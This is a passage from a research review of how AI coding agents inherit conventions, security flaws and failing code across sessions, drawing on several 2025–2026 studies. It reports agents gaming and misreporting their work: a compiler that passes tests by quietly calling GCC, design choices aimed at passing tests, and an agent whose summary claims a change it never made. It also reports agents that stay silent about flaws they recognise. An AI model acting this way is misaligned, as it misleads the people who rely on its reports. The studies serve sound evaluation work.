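By contrast, agents have almost always followed written rules about identifiers. A rule such as "use text identifiers" specifies exactly what to write, whereas with a general warning the agent has to notice which of the patterns it has just read is unsafe.

The agents often knew enough to recognize the flaws in their own code. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the insecure code they had just written, they identified the specific flaw 70% of the time. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76% of cases, it said it was following code elsewhere in the project, which had a similar flaw. A model's account of its own reasons isn't strong evidence by itself, but here it agrees with what happened when the researchers changed the code. The agents rarely warned about the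 flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in its final message in 12% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 6%, and the other three agents never did.

By contrast, *SoK* (2025), an earlier review of security problems in AI coding tools, reports that models shown a single insecure function generally didn't reproduce its flaw. The functions were at most 2,000 characters long, and the models weren't exploring a repository. The two findings are compatible if copying depends on how much the task relies on the example. Sun and colleagues found that surrounding code had only small effects when it was independent of the task, but large effects when the agent had to read it to do the job. Flaws that didn't apply to the new application had almost no consistent effect.

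Ordinary tests don't catch many of these flaws, so the next session has no obvious sign that something is wrong. Even visible failures may remain, because agents rarely repair the failing tests they inherit, according to *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026).

### What agents fail to pick up

Other evidence shows agents missing conventions that the repository contains. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 160 norms from six Python projects and checked whether agents met them in 121 tasks. It tested three small models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without additional guidance, the agents met 88% to 96% of the norms about how the program behaves, but only 25% to 34% of those about what a contribution should include, such as tests, documentation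 and style. They met 43% to 52% of the norms that the task description didn't state.

In one task, Qwen added an option to Jinja, a program for generating web pages. The change passed all 171 checks but had no entry in the project's changelog, which the contribution guide requires. The code the agent was writing didn't depend on that entry. In the experiments on precedent, by contrast, the agent had to choose an identifier format to write the endpoint, and the files it was most likely to read contained one.

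That explanation doesn't cover every case. Tiktoken, which splits text into tokens, has a function that repairs certain malformed characters when they cause an error. DeepSeek added a new way of splitting text that called the same underlying code but left out the repair, even though the existing function had a comment explaining why it was necessary. The agent kept the repair in the old path, as the task required. A larger model might have noticed the omission, but He and colleagues didn't test one.

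Reviewers of real projects saw similar gaps. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined agents' pull requests on GitHub and found that mismatched style accounted for 23% of revisions and missing documentation for 29%. These are shares of the revisions that people made, so they don't measure how often agents matched the style initially.

Messy code can also make more work for an agent, even when the agent doesn't copy it. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in code cleanliness, and ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks in both versions. The agent passed about 91% of the hidden tests in the clean version and 92% in the messy one, but in the clean version it used 7% fewer input tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The savings varied a lot, and some tasks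 took more tokens in the clean version because the code was spread over more places. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes the tool they used to measure cleanliness. They didn't check whether the agent wrote messier code in the messier repository.

### From one endpoint to a long project

In all of these experiments, the agent received a specific task, and the precedents concerned details such as a name, a format or a missing check. The results show that existing code strongly affects how a session carries out its task, but the experiments did not test which task it would choose next or what it would think the project was for.

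The experiment's results suggest which details are likely to survive. If every session would use number identifiers anyway, existing code isn't needed to keep them consistent. The existing code matters when an early session departs from the default, perhaps because a user asked for text identifiers in a conversation that no later session can see. If that session wrote all the task files, the next one will probably use text too, as all 60 sessions did in the experiment. If only one of three files uses text, most sessions will go back to numbers, and each of them will add another file with numbers for later sessions to copy.

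Projects also add features that have no closely related code. If the task manager needed comments as well as tasks and projects, a session would have only the task and project files to follow. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this case, because their project files always competed with task files. The web applications of Sun and colleagues come closer, since the new application had neighbours but no code of its own. The security of the neighbours changed the result by 7.8 points on average, much less than in the C and C++ projects. That result concerns security flaws rather than naming conventions, but a convention may also weaken when a project adds a new kind of feature, unless someone writes it down.

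None of these experiments tracked a precedent across successive sessions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) did have agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code, with only the working directory carried over. The code became less well structured over time in 77% of the agents' projects, compared with 53% of 473 repositories by human developers. The agents' code also became more verbose about seven times as fast as the human code. Agents would produce this pattern if they copied the flaws in their earlier code, but also if they wrote verbose code regardless of what was in the repository. Separating the two explanations would take a second set of runs in which someone cleans up the code between sessions.

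## How test results choose the next task, and how failures are passed on

Test results can influence which task a session takes on, and existing code then influences how the session does it. Suppose a shopping-basket test expects a total of 10 euros, but the program returns 5. The output names the test, shows both numbers and often points to a line of code. A session with no memory of the project can start work from that output alone, because it has a specific fault to fix and can rerun the test to check the repair.

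Test results also go out of date less easily than a written list of tasks. An entry in Anthropic's feature list stays marked as passing until a session changes it, whereas a test suite gives a new result every time a session runs it. But once every test passes, the suite no longer shows what to do next. A session that relies on it will stop or look for work elsewhere, even if the program lacks features that nobody has written a test for.

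### A C compiler built by 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a large project from February 2026 in which agents worked mainly from test results. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini asked 16 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions produced about 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000.

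Each agent runs in its own loop, similar to Ralph, with a prompt to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result is perfect. No agent coordinates the others, and the harness doesn't enforce any process for managing larger goals.

Agents claim tasks with lock files to avoid duplicating work. Before starting a task, an agent writes a text file, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, git accepts only the first claim, and the second agent must pick another task. When an agent finishes, it merges the other agents' changes with its own, uploads the result and removes the lock. Each task has its own lock file, unlike Cursor's single locked file, so a lock that an agent fails to remove blocks only that task.

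Carlini left the choice of task to each session, and most picked what he calls the "next most obvious" problem. While many tests were still failing, each agent could work on a different one. After the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to get a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile, and fixed whatever went wrong.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the environment around them. The tests print only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and save the details in log files. Each error is on a single line with the word ERROR and its cause, so it is easy to find with a text search. Claude also can't tell how much time is passing and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stays the same between runs, so the agent can notice when it has broken something.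 The samples differ between agents and together cover the whole suite.

The sessions also had notes to work from. Carlini told agents to keep detailed progress files, and an agent stuck on a bug would often list the approaches that had failed. He didn't run the project without those files or with weaker tests, so its success can't show how much the files and the tests each contributed.

### Using GCC to divide up one large failure

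The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one huge task, whereas a test suite has hundreds of separate results. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 agents achieved no more than running one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to handle the kernel correctly. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow the search.

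Agents could now find different bugs in different files and fix them in parallel. Some files compiled correctly on their own but failed when combined with another, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs. One uninformative failure from the same kernel had become many smaller ones, each specific enough for a session to work on.

### What the compiler's tests missed

Carlini warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. He watched for mistakes that the tests missed and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end of the project, Claude often broke an existing feature when it added a new one. He responded with continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on new commits, and with stricter rules against commits that break existing code. He still couldn't remove all of the compiler's limitations, and he reports that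 new features and fixes frequently broke working code.

A test that checks only whether the Linux kernel starts would pass even if Claude's compiler hadn't compiled all of it. On ordinary PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 KB. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for this stage, which Carlini describes as cheating.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code in detail in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation. But he thinks several design choices were meant to pass tests rather than to solve problems generally, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

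The compiler researcher John Regehr tested it with programs that generate random C code. After 11 bug fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 tests no longer made the compiler produce wrong code. A second generator, with about as many tests, found no further errors of this kind. The original suites had therefore missed at least 11 serious bugs. Regehr's results are compatible with Lattner's criticism, which also covers things random tests don't check, such as the design of the code.

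### Inheriting failures that sessions can't see

Carlini's agents could see which tests failed. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026) examines agents that can't. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The changes are small, typically 17 lines in one file.

Agents did the second and third tasks of each sequence twice, each time in a fresh session. One run started from the code that the project's developers had written for the preceding tasks. The other started from the code the agent itself had written for them. Because the task, the agent and the hidden tests were the same, the effect of the starting code is

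Δ = share solved from the agent's own code − share solved from the developers' code.

The researchers checked that the developers' changes, applied in order, still pass the tests from earlier tasks. They removed the few tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code is responsible.

The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, agents solved about 46% of the later tasks when starting from the developers' code and 40% when starting from their own, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse when starting from their own code. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the runs that would later continue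 from the agents' own code did 1.8 points better, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gap. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

A maintainer would also want earlier features to keep working. The gap increases to 14.0 points when success requires passing the tests for all earlier tasks as well as the new one. The table divides the pairs by the state of the agent's own code at the start of the task.

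| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference in new tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's starting code already failed a test from an earlier task. For the second task in a sequence, this means the agent hadn't solved the first one. By the third task, the agent may also have broken code that had worked. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had made no valid change in the preceding task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results.

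Another 26% involved missing names or functions that didn't accept the expected inputs. Some of these failures may have occurred because the hidden tests assume the developers' way of organizing the code. But even when all the inherited failures were wrong results, the share of new tasks agents solved was 4.4 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, so mismatched names can't explain the whole effect.

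### How one fault became two

An inherited failure can cause another, as happened in python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of changes between versions of a file. Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first had to add a function that reads such a list from text. The library's developers had wrapped the text so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the line-ending characters, and the hidden tests failed.

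In the next task, the agent had to let the library's main class accept text directly. It wrapped the text and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read the line-splitting function it had written earlier and reused the same method. The original fault remained, and the new task failed for the same reason. Agents tend to follow closely related code when they choose a name or a format, and here the same tendency spread a bug.

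The session had no failing test that revealed the fault. Agents never saw the hidden tests, nobody asked them to repair earlier work, and no conversation carried over. The 1.9% in the table therefore means that agents working on something else rarely notice and repair an old fault without being alerted to it. It doesn't show that they ignore failures they can see. The figure may also miss some repairs, because it counts only sessions that also solved the new task.

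The researchers recommend that agents run the tests of earlier tasks before they finish, so that they can fix a fault while the change is still small. But their experiment had no runs in which agents could see those tests, so it doesn't show how many of the inherited faults the agents would have fixed. In Carlini's project, continuous integration served much the same purpose as the recommended test runs.

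The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's code passed all earlier tests. The researchers then excluded the few cases where earlier work had already completed the next task, or where they couldn't check whether it had. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. These tasks were easier than average, as the success rates in the table show, but both runs in a pair faced the same task.

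### Faults that existing tests don't catch

Passing all the earlier tests doesn't guarantee that code is sound. Another SWE-Maintain sequence uses parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules. The first task was to make it work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined a replacement for `xrange` that worked throughout the file, while the agent changed only the places the task affected. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history then used `xrange` elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version, for a reason unrelated to the new task.

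Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, looked for this kind of hidden difference on a larger scale. They took real programming tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the contents of selected functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed the tests that the human version passed and didn't already solve the benchmark task. The agent then attempted that task twice, once on the human code and once on the agent-written code.

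The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. On the tasks that all four could attempt, success was lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, equal in one and higher in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Some groups were very small. For example, Claude's success rate on one benchmark was 6.2 points higher on agent-written code because of a single task out of 16. Across all runs, including those on tasks that only some models attempted, success was about 5 points lower on agent-written code.

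In 454 cases, the agent succeeded on only one version, and 64% of the time it was the human-written one. The odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.8 times as high when the agent-written code handled unusual input or errors differently. For example, the human version might stop with an error if a value was missing, while the agent's version filled in a default and carried on. Standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length didn't predict which version would succeed.

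This explains only part of the gap. Another language model examined 262 cases where only the human version led to success and the agent-written code behaved differently. It traced the failed test to that difference in 21% of them, while most of the failures had some other or unknown cause. The agent had left the difference unchanged in 86% of the cases, so it would still be there for the next session.

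### Code that gets messier as it grows

*SlopCodeBench* examines the structure of the code more closely. It has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code, then extends it to other languages and adds more complex kinds of search. An agent that builds the rules of Python into the core of the program has to rework that core to add the next language. Each stage is a fresh session with hidden tests. The instructions specify only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it in later stages.

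One of the benchmark's measures, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function f has a weight of

mass(f) = c(f) × √n(f),

where c is roughly the number of different paths through the function and n is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. For instance, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, they also have a combined mass of 200, and erosion is 0.5.

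Erosion rises when agents keep adding to a function that is already complicated. Over eight stages of one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240. It repeated nearly identical code for each of seven settings instead of writing one shared helper function.

But erosion had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.02). Instructing three models to write cleaner code lowered erosion by 34% to 58% but did not make the programs more reliable. The share of stages that passed every test fell by 2.4 percentage points on average.

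Messier code was weakly correlated with higher costs at the next stage (0.17). Program length was much more strongly correlated with cost (0.50). Stages at the end of a problem also cost 2.2 times as much, on average, as those at the start.

### How far the three studies agree

The main results of *SlopCodeBench* and SWE-Maintain are compatible, although the two appear to disagree about whether agents write code that is hard to build on. Code can become more complicated and the next session can still extend it. SWE-Maintain found no link between the complexity of an agent's earlier change and a later failure, although it had only 36 such failures to examine.

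Costs are harder to compare. When both runs in SWE-Maintain succeeded, agents used only about 3% more tokens on their own code than on human code. But they were building on at most two small changes, whereas a program in SlopCodeBench can go through eight stages of major additions. However, SlopCodeBench never starts an agent from human code at a later stage, so its rising costs could come from longer programs and harder tasks, which might have made a well-organized human program more expensive to extend too.

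SWE-Maintain and the experiment by Patel and colleagues both compare agent-written code that passes earlier tests with human code. SWE-Maintain finds no clear disadvantage for the agent-written code, but Patel and colleagues find one of about 5 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this conflict, because SWE-Maintain's confidence interval for new tasks solved extends only to a 4.0-point disadvantage.

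Part of the answer may be that passing the earlier tests was weaker evidence of correct code in Patel and colleagues' experiment than in SWE-Maintain. Their agents rewrote existing functions, which may have handled unusual cases that no test covered. A rewrite could lose one of those cases and still pass, and the next task could then depend on it. In SWE-Maintain, agents made small additions to code that mostly stayed as the developers had written it, so they had fewer chances to lose such details. If so, some of the disadvantage that Patel and colleagues found also came from inherited faults that no test had yet exposed.

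In SWE-Maintain, agents did better from their own code when their earlier change touched functions that the next task needed. The difference in results is therefore unlikely to come from the quarter or so of later tasks that were independent of the agent's earlier work. The choice of models may also matter, since Patel and colleagues tested older ones, which may have written less careful code. The models may also have seen the human code in their training data, which would have made it easier to work with. Neither experiment can show which of these differences matters most.

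### Results with late-2026 models

Neither of the paired experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, but the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes several. A stage counts as fully solved if the program passes the tests for that stage and all earlier stages. The "new tests" column excludes tests from earlier stages. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns.

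| Model and effort setting | Fully solved | New tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

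Opus 4.7 fully solved only 8.2% of stages on this benchmark, and Anthropic's models have improved considerably since then. But the best overall result is only slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. Missing one detail in the hidden tests is enough to fail a stage. On the core tests alone, Opus 5.5 at medium effort passed 74% of stages and GPT-5.5 passed 67%.

GPT-6 Astra's code is now less redundant than the code in the human repositories measured for the benchmark, which had an average verbosity of 0.19, but its erosion is still well above their average of 0.34. Opus 5.5 wrote much better-structured code at the higher effort setting but fully solved slightly fewer stages, which again suggests that structure and success are largely separate.

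Earlier failures still account for much of the difference between the two success rates. GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests in 62 of the 196 stages, but in 30 of those the program failed at least one test from an earlier stage. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the program was already failing that test when the session began or started failing it during the session.

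## What code and commit history leave out

Tests catch a mistake only if someone wrote a test for it, and many of a project's decisions never appear in the tests or the code. In *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, Roland Leth (2026) gives an example from a food-journal app he develops with Claude Code. He had banned a word from the interface because it implied more certainty than the app could deliver. He replaced it everywhere and checked the whole product for leftovers, but forgot to write the ban down. A few weeks later, in a new session, Claude Code wrote interface text that used the word again.

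The new text was reasonable in itself, and nothing in the repository conflicted with it. Leth points out that users can notice when a model argues against a decision and overrule it. If the model has never come across the decision, its output looks like ordinary work.

An agent can pick up a choice that is visible in the code. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, sessions kept using text identifiers because the files they read contained some. But a ban leaves no example to copy, so once Leth removed the word, his app looked the same as one whose developer had never thought of using it.

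### What a later session can't work out

The finished code also omits rejected options. If a team tries a method, finds it too slow and replaces it, the code contains only the replacement. An agent in a later session may then suggest the slow method as an improvement.

Postponed work is also hard to recognize. A missing check might be an oversight or a shortcut the team plans to fix before launch. Leth finds that he can't tell the two apart after a couple of weeks, so he has the agent keep a journal that records the date each postponed item first came up. If an item is still there months later, the reason for postponing it probably no longer applies.

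Code doesn't show whether a requirement still applies. A workaround for an old phone looks the same after the last user has replaced that phone. Agents often guess when a fact like this is missing, so they may keep the workaround after it's no longer needed or delete it too early.

The transcript of a session contains some of this information, including failed attempts and intermediate decisions that are missing from the final code. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave such transcripts to agents reviewing 339 pieces of agent-written code, and concluded that the transcripts are a useful addition to the code. But finding more of the problems this way could take more tokens and time. A fresh session also normally starts without the transcript.

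### What commits add

The commit history preserves part of what the current files leave out. The order of commits shows which version replaced which, so an agent can find an abandoned method if someone committed it. Each commit shows which files changed together, even if they have no visible link, and its message can explain the reason for the change.

Claude Code supplies recent commits at the start, but an agent has to run git commands to look further back. For example, `git blame` shows the commit that last changed each line. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a controlling agent delegates all the coding and uses commands like these to inspect what its workers committed. The agents in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) search old commit messages to work out which files a new bug is likely to involve.

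The measured benefits of giving agents a project's history are mostly small. *HAFixAgent* (2025) gave a repair agent information from the commits that last changed the faulty lines. When the agent already knew where the fault was, the net gain was 4.4% on a set of Java bugs and 1.1% on a set of Python bugs. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) made a project's past pull requests searchable, and the average share of issues that six models resolved rose from 69.2% to 72.9%.

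Benchmarks can also exaggerate the value of history. They usually set a repository back to the moment before a bug was fixed, but sometimes leave the later commits, including the fix, in its history. When *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed those commits, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 8 percentage points. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), an instruction to read the history before editing appeared to help several Qwen models considerably, but much of their performance came from future commits, which an agent working on a real project would not have.

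### Rebuilding a history from one merged change

Grouping changes into commits is useful only if whoever made the changes split them sensibly. Agents often end a session with one large change that mixes a new feature, a bug fix, tests and settings. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether agents can sort such a change into separate commits afterwards.

The benchmark has 800 episodes from ten established Python projects, including pytest and Flask. In each episode, one developer made two to eight commits in a row, at most 48 hours apart. The agent received these commits merged into a single change, along with the project as it was before them, but without any git history. The agent had to assign every edited block of lines to a commit, choose how many commits to make and put them in order.

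The main score compares the agent's grouping with the developer's:

score = (A − E) / (M − E).

A is the number of pairs of blocks that share a commit in both histories, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of same-commit pairs in the two histories. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

The table also shows how often the agent assigned every block exactly once. For the last column, the researchers undid one commit at a time and reran the tests, which was informative in 151 episodes. The column gives the share of resulting test failures that appeared for only one commit. A high value means the commits separate the program's behaviours well.

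| History made by | Agreement with developer | Complete answers out of 800 | Failures tied to one commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 0.46 | 798 | 92% |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.43 | 712 | 87% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.31 | 652 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.29 | 550 | 78% |
| Rule: one commit per file | 0.34 | – | – |
| The developer | 1 | – | 92% |

Two of the four agents did worse than the simple rule of making one commit per file. That rule has clear limits, because about 60% of the developers' commits touched several files, and in 35% of episodes at least one file contained edits from different commits. The agents typically made similar mistakes, such as grouping unrelated edits because the edits were in the same file, or attaching a test to the nearest change instead of the one it tested.

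Developers can reasonably divide the same change in different ways, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that more than half of GPT-5.4's grouping was wrong. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 agreed more with each other (0.59) than either did with the developers. GPT-5.4's history worked about as well as the original for undoing a single commit. These models are also older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

Lin and colleagues did not score the commit messages or measure how a better history affects later agents. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that effect in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*. They collected 453 agent-made changes that had broken working tests and asked other agents to repair the damage. In one condition, the repair agent also received a history in which a tool called RucTangle had split the change into smaller commits. The tool checks that the project's tests still load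 after every commit, then searches the history for the commit where the failures began.

With this history, the share of attempts that repaired the damage without breaking anything else rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8% to 36.0% for Nemotron. Some of the gain probably came from naming the suspect commit, since histories from two other tools, which split the changes without naming a suspect, raised success by only 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

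On a smaller sample, two more models improved, one stayed the same and GPT-6 Luna's successful repairs fell from 75 to 73. All six models fixed the original failures more often with the history, but five also broke other tests more often.

### Reasons in commit messages

An agent can partly reconstruct the order and grouping of changes from the code, but not the reasons for them. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, looked for the reasons behind 63 commits in five Java projects. They found the goal of the change in 60 of the commit messages, an explanation of why it was needed in only 10, and a mention of an alternative in none.

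In one commit message in OkHttp, a library for web requests, a developer wrote only that the project was dropping support for ALPN, a protocol feature. The explanation was in GitHub discussions, where developers described crashes on Android 4.4 and considered several workarounds. A copy of the repository doesn't include those discussions, so an agent needs access to GitHub to read them.

Even that access often wouldn't have revealed why a change was needed. For 29 of the 63 commits, Sun, Saha and colleagues found no statement of the reason in the messages, code comments or linked discussions, and they found no description of a constraint for any commit. These commits date from 2021 or earlier, and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the quality of agents' own messages remains largely unexplored. Human-written messages can also leave out some of what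 changed. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), messages covered on average 63% of the kinds of change in each commit.

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes recording decisions in the commit message itself. An agent usually has the reasons in its context window when it commits, so writing them down takes little extra work. Lore uses labelled lines at the end of the message, a format that git already supports. For a decision like Leth's, an invented message could be:

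```
Stop presenting calorie counts as exact

Constraint: The app can only estimate portion sizes
Rejected: Keep "exact" and add a footnote | few users read it
Directive: Do not use "exact" in interface text
Not-tested: Text inside images
```

Other labels record how confident the author is and how easily someone could reverse the change. Unlike a separate document, the commit message stays attached to the change it explains. A constraint can still expire, so the proposed tool includes a command to list constraints that may be out of date.

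A session also has to find the commit message. Lore recommends loading a file's history before editing it, which works well for a workaround in that file. But a session that creates a new screen starts with a file that has no history, so it would have to search the whole project for directives to learn that a word is banned. An instruction file is a better place for a rule like this, since the harness loads it in every session.

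Stetsenko suggests a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project, one with Lore and one with ordinary commit messages, but reports no results. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which agents made individual repairs using messages that RucTangle generated.

In one case, an agent working on the library pydantic-xml had added a call that marks part of a document as processed, but the call also erased that part before the program read it. In one attempt without the history, Qwen removed the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. With the history, Qwen learned from the message why the call was there and moved it to after the reading step. All the tests then passed.

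In another case, an agent had deleted necessary line breaks from the help text of a program called poethepoet, and the generated message wrongly described them as redundant. Qwen found the deletion and repeatedly considered restoring the line breaks, but kept returning to the message and wondering whether the tests were at fault. It ran out of steps without changing anything. In a second attempt with the same message, it had similar doubts but made the repair.

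RucTangle's model wrote that explanation later, from the project and the finished change. A message written during the session that made the change could give the actual reason, which is what Lore is meant to provide. But if the agent had deleted the line breaks because they seemed redundant, that message would have been just as misleading. Stetsenko acknowledges that a structured format makes such claims easier to check but doesn't make them true.

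### Taking over a project with its full history

If the whole conversation were kept, no one would have to decide what to write down. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can use such a record. Its benchmark, ReqMemBench, draws on 44 real projects in which a client and a worker exchanged messages about software, documents or circuit boards. An agent takes over partway through, with the earlier messages, the client's latest request and the project files, and has 30 minutes to make the requested change.

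The researchers could test the finished work for 37 requests from seven projects. A delivery is complete if it passes three checks: the project builds or its files are valid, the requested change is present, and earlier requirements still hold. The experiment used six configurations: four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, in Codex CLI, and two Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code. For each row of the table, every configuration attempted each request once, for a total of 222 runs.

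| What the agent received | Builds | Requested change works | Earlier requirements hold | Complete delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history and request | 58.56% | 6.31% | 51.35% | 4.95% |
| Relevant messages and request | 47.30% | 3.15% | 40.54% | 2.70% |
| Correct earlier requirements and request | 60.36% | 4.95% | 54.05% | 4.50% |
| Correct updated requirements | 96.40% | 9.01% | 90.99% | 8.11% |

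Agents given the full history, which averaged 187 messages, completed 11 of the 222 deliveries, so having more of the record wasn't enough to let them continue the project. The length of the history wasn't the main obstacle either, because they completed only 6 when the researchers cut it to the nine or so messages that mattered. Every run included either messages or a correct list of requirements, so the experiment didn't test how agents would do with only the project files and the request.

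An agent that takes over a project has to recover the current requirements and then carry them out in the existing project. Wang and colleagues tested the first step separately by asking agents, without access to the project, to list the requirements that would apply after each of 349 requests. The history contained enough information to do this in 312 cases, but none of the six agent configurations produced a fully correct list in any of those cases.

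One wrong detail was enough to fail, but agents also did poorly under partial-credit scoring, where Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.17 out of 1. Agents had more trouble getting the details of earlier requirements right than finding the relevant messages. GPT-6 Astra found 92% of the relevant evidence, though most of the messages it cited were irrelevant. GPT-6 Sol identified 68% of the earlier requirements but scored only 0.27 out of 1 on the details of those it had identified.

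Agents could also lose a requirement after finding it. In one circuit-board project, the client wanted the battery connector on the rear side. Opus 5.5 correctly noted that the existing requirements included eight mounting holes. It then left the holes out of the updated list in the same answer, although the client hadn't withdrawn them.

For the last row of the table, the researchers gave the agent a list of the correct updated requirements, so it didn't have to do this part of the job. Complete deliveries rose only from 11 to 18 out of 222. Most failures remained even with an accurate description of the result. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of correct requirements, because the list also replaced the client's own words, and the small number of projects makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

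The third row is harder to interpret because in 86 of those 222 runs, the agent asked for clarification before coding, which the researchers counted as a failure.

Agents could have achieved the high rates for building and for earlier requirements in the last row without changing anything, because the researchers had chosen projects that already passed both checks. Of the 219 projects that agents submitted in this condition, 184 passed both checks but lacked the requested change.

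In its attempt at the battery connector, GPT-5.6 Sol had the correct requirements and updated the design summary to put the connector on the back of the board. But the board file it delivered was identical to the original. A later session that relied on the summary would wrongly assume the board file had been changed.

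## How much notes and memory files help the next session

In ReqMemBench, agents that received a project's whole conversation history rarely completed the next request. Notes are much shorter than a full history because an agent chose what to keep in an earlier session. But the agent in the next session can also read the repository, so a note helps only if it contains something that the repository lacks or that would take work to find there.

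*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether notes help when the repository lacks a fact the agent needs. In a small test project, two login modules export the same function, and nothing in the code shows which one the team approved. Without notes, agents in fresh sessions called the choice a tie and picked the wrong module in all five trials. When an earlier session had left a note recording the decision, they always picked the right one. A leading model and Claude Haiku, a smaller one, had the same results, because neither could infer the decision from the code.

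The agents without notes probably defaulted to the same module, since random guesses would have been right about half the time. If the team had approved that module, the note would have made no difference.

### Inheriting the results of an investigation

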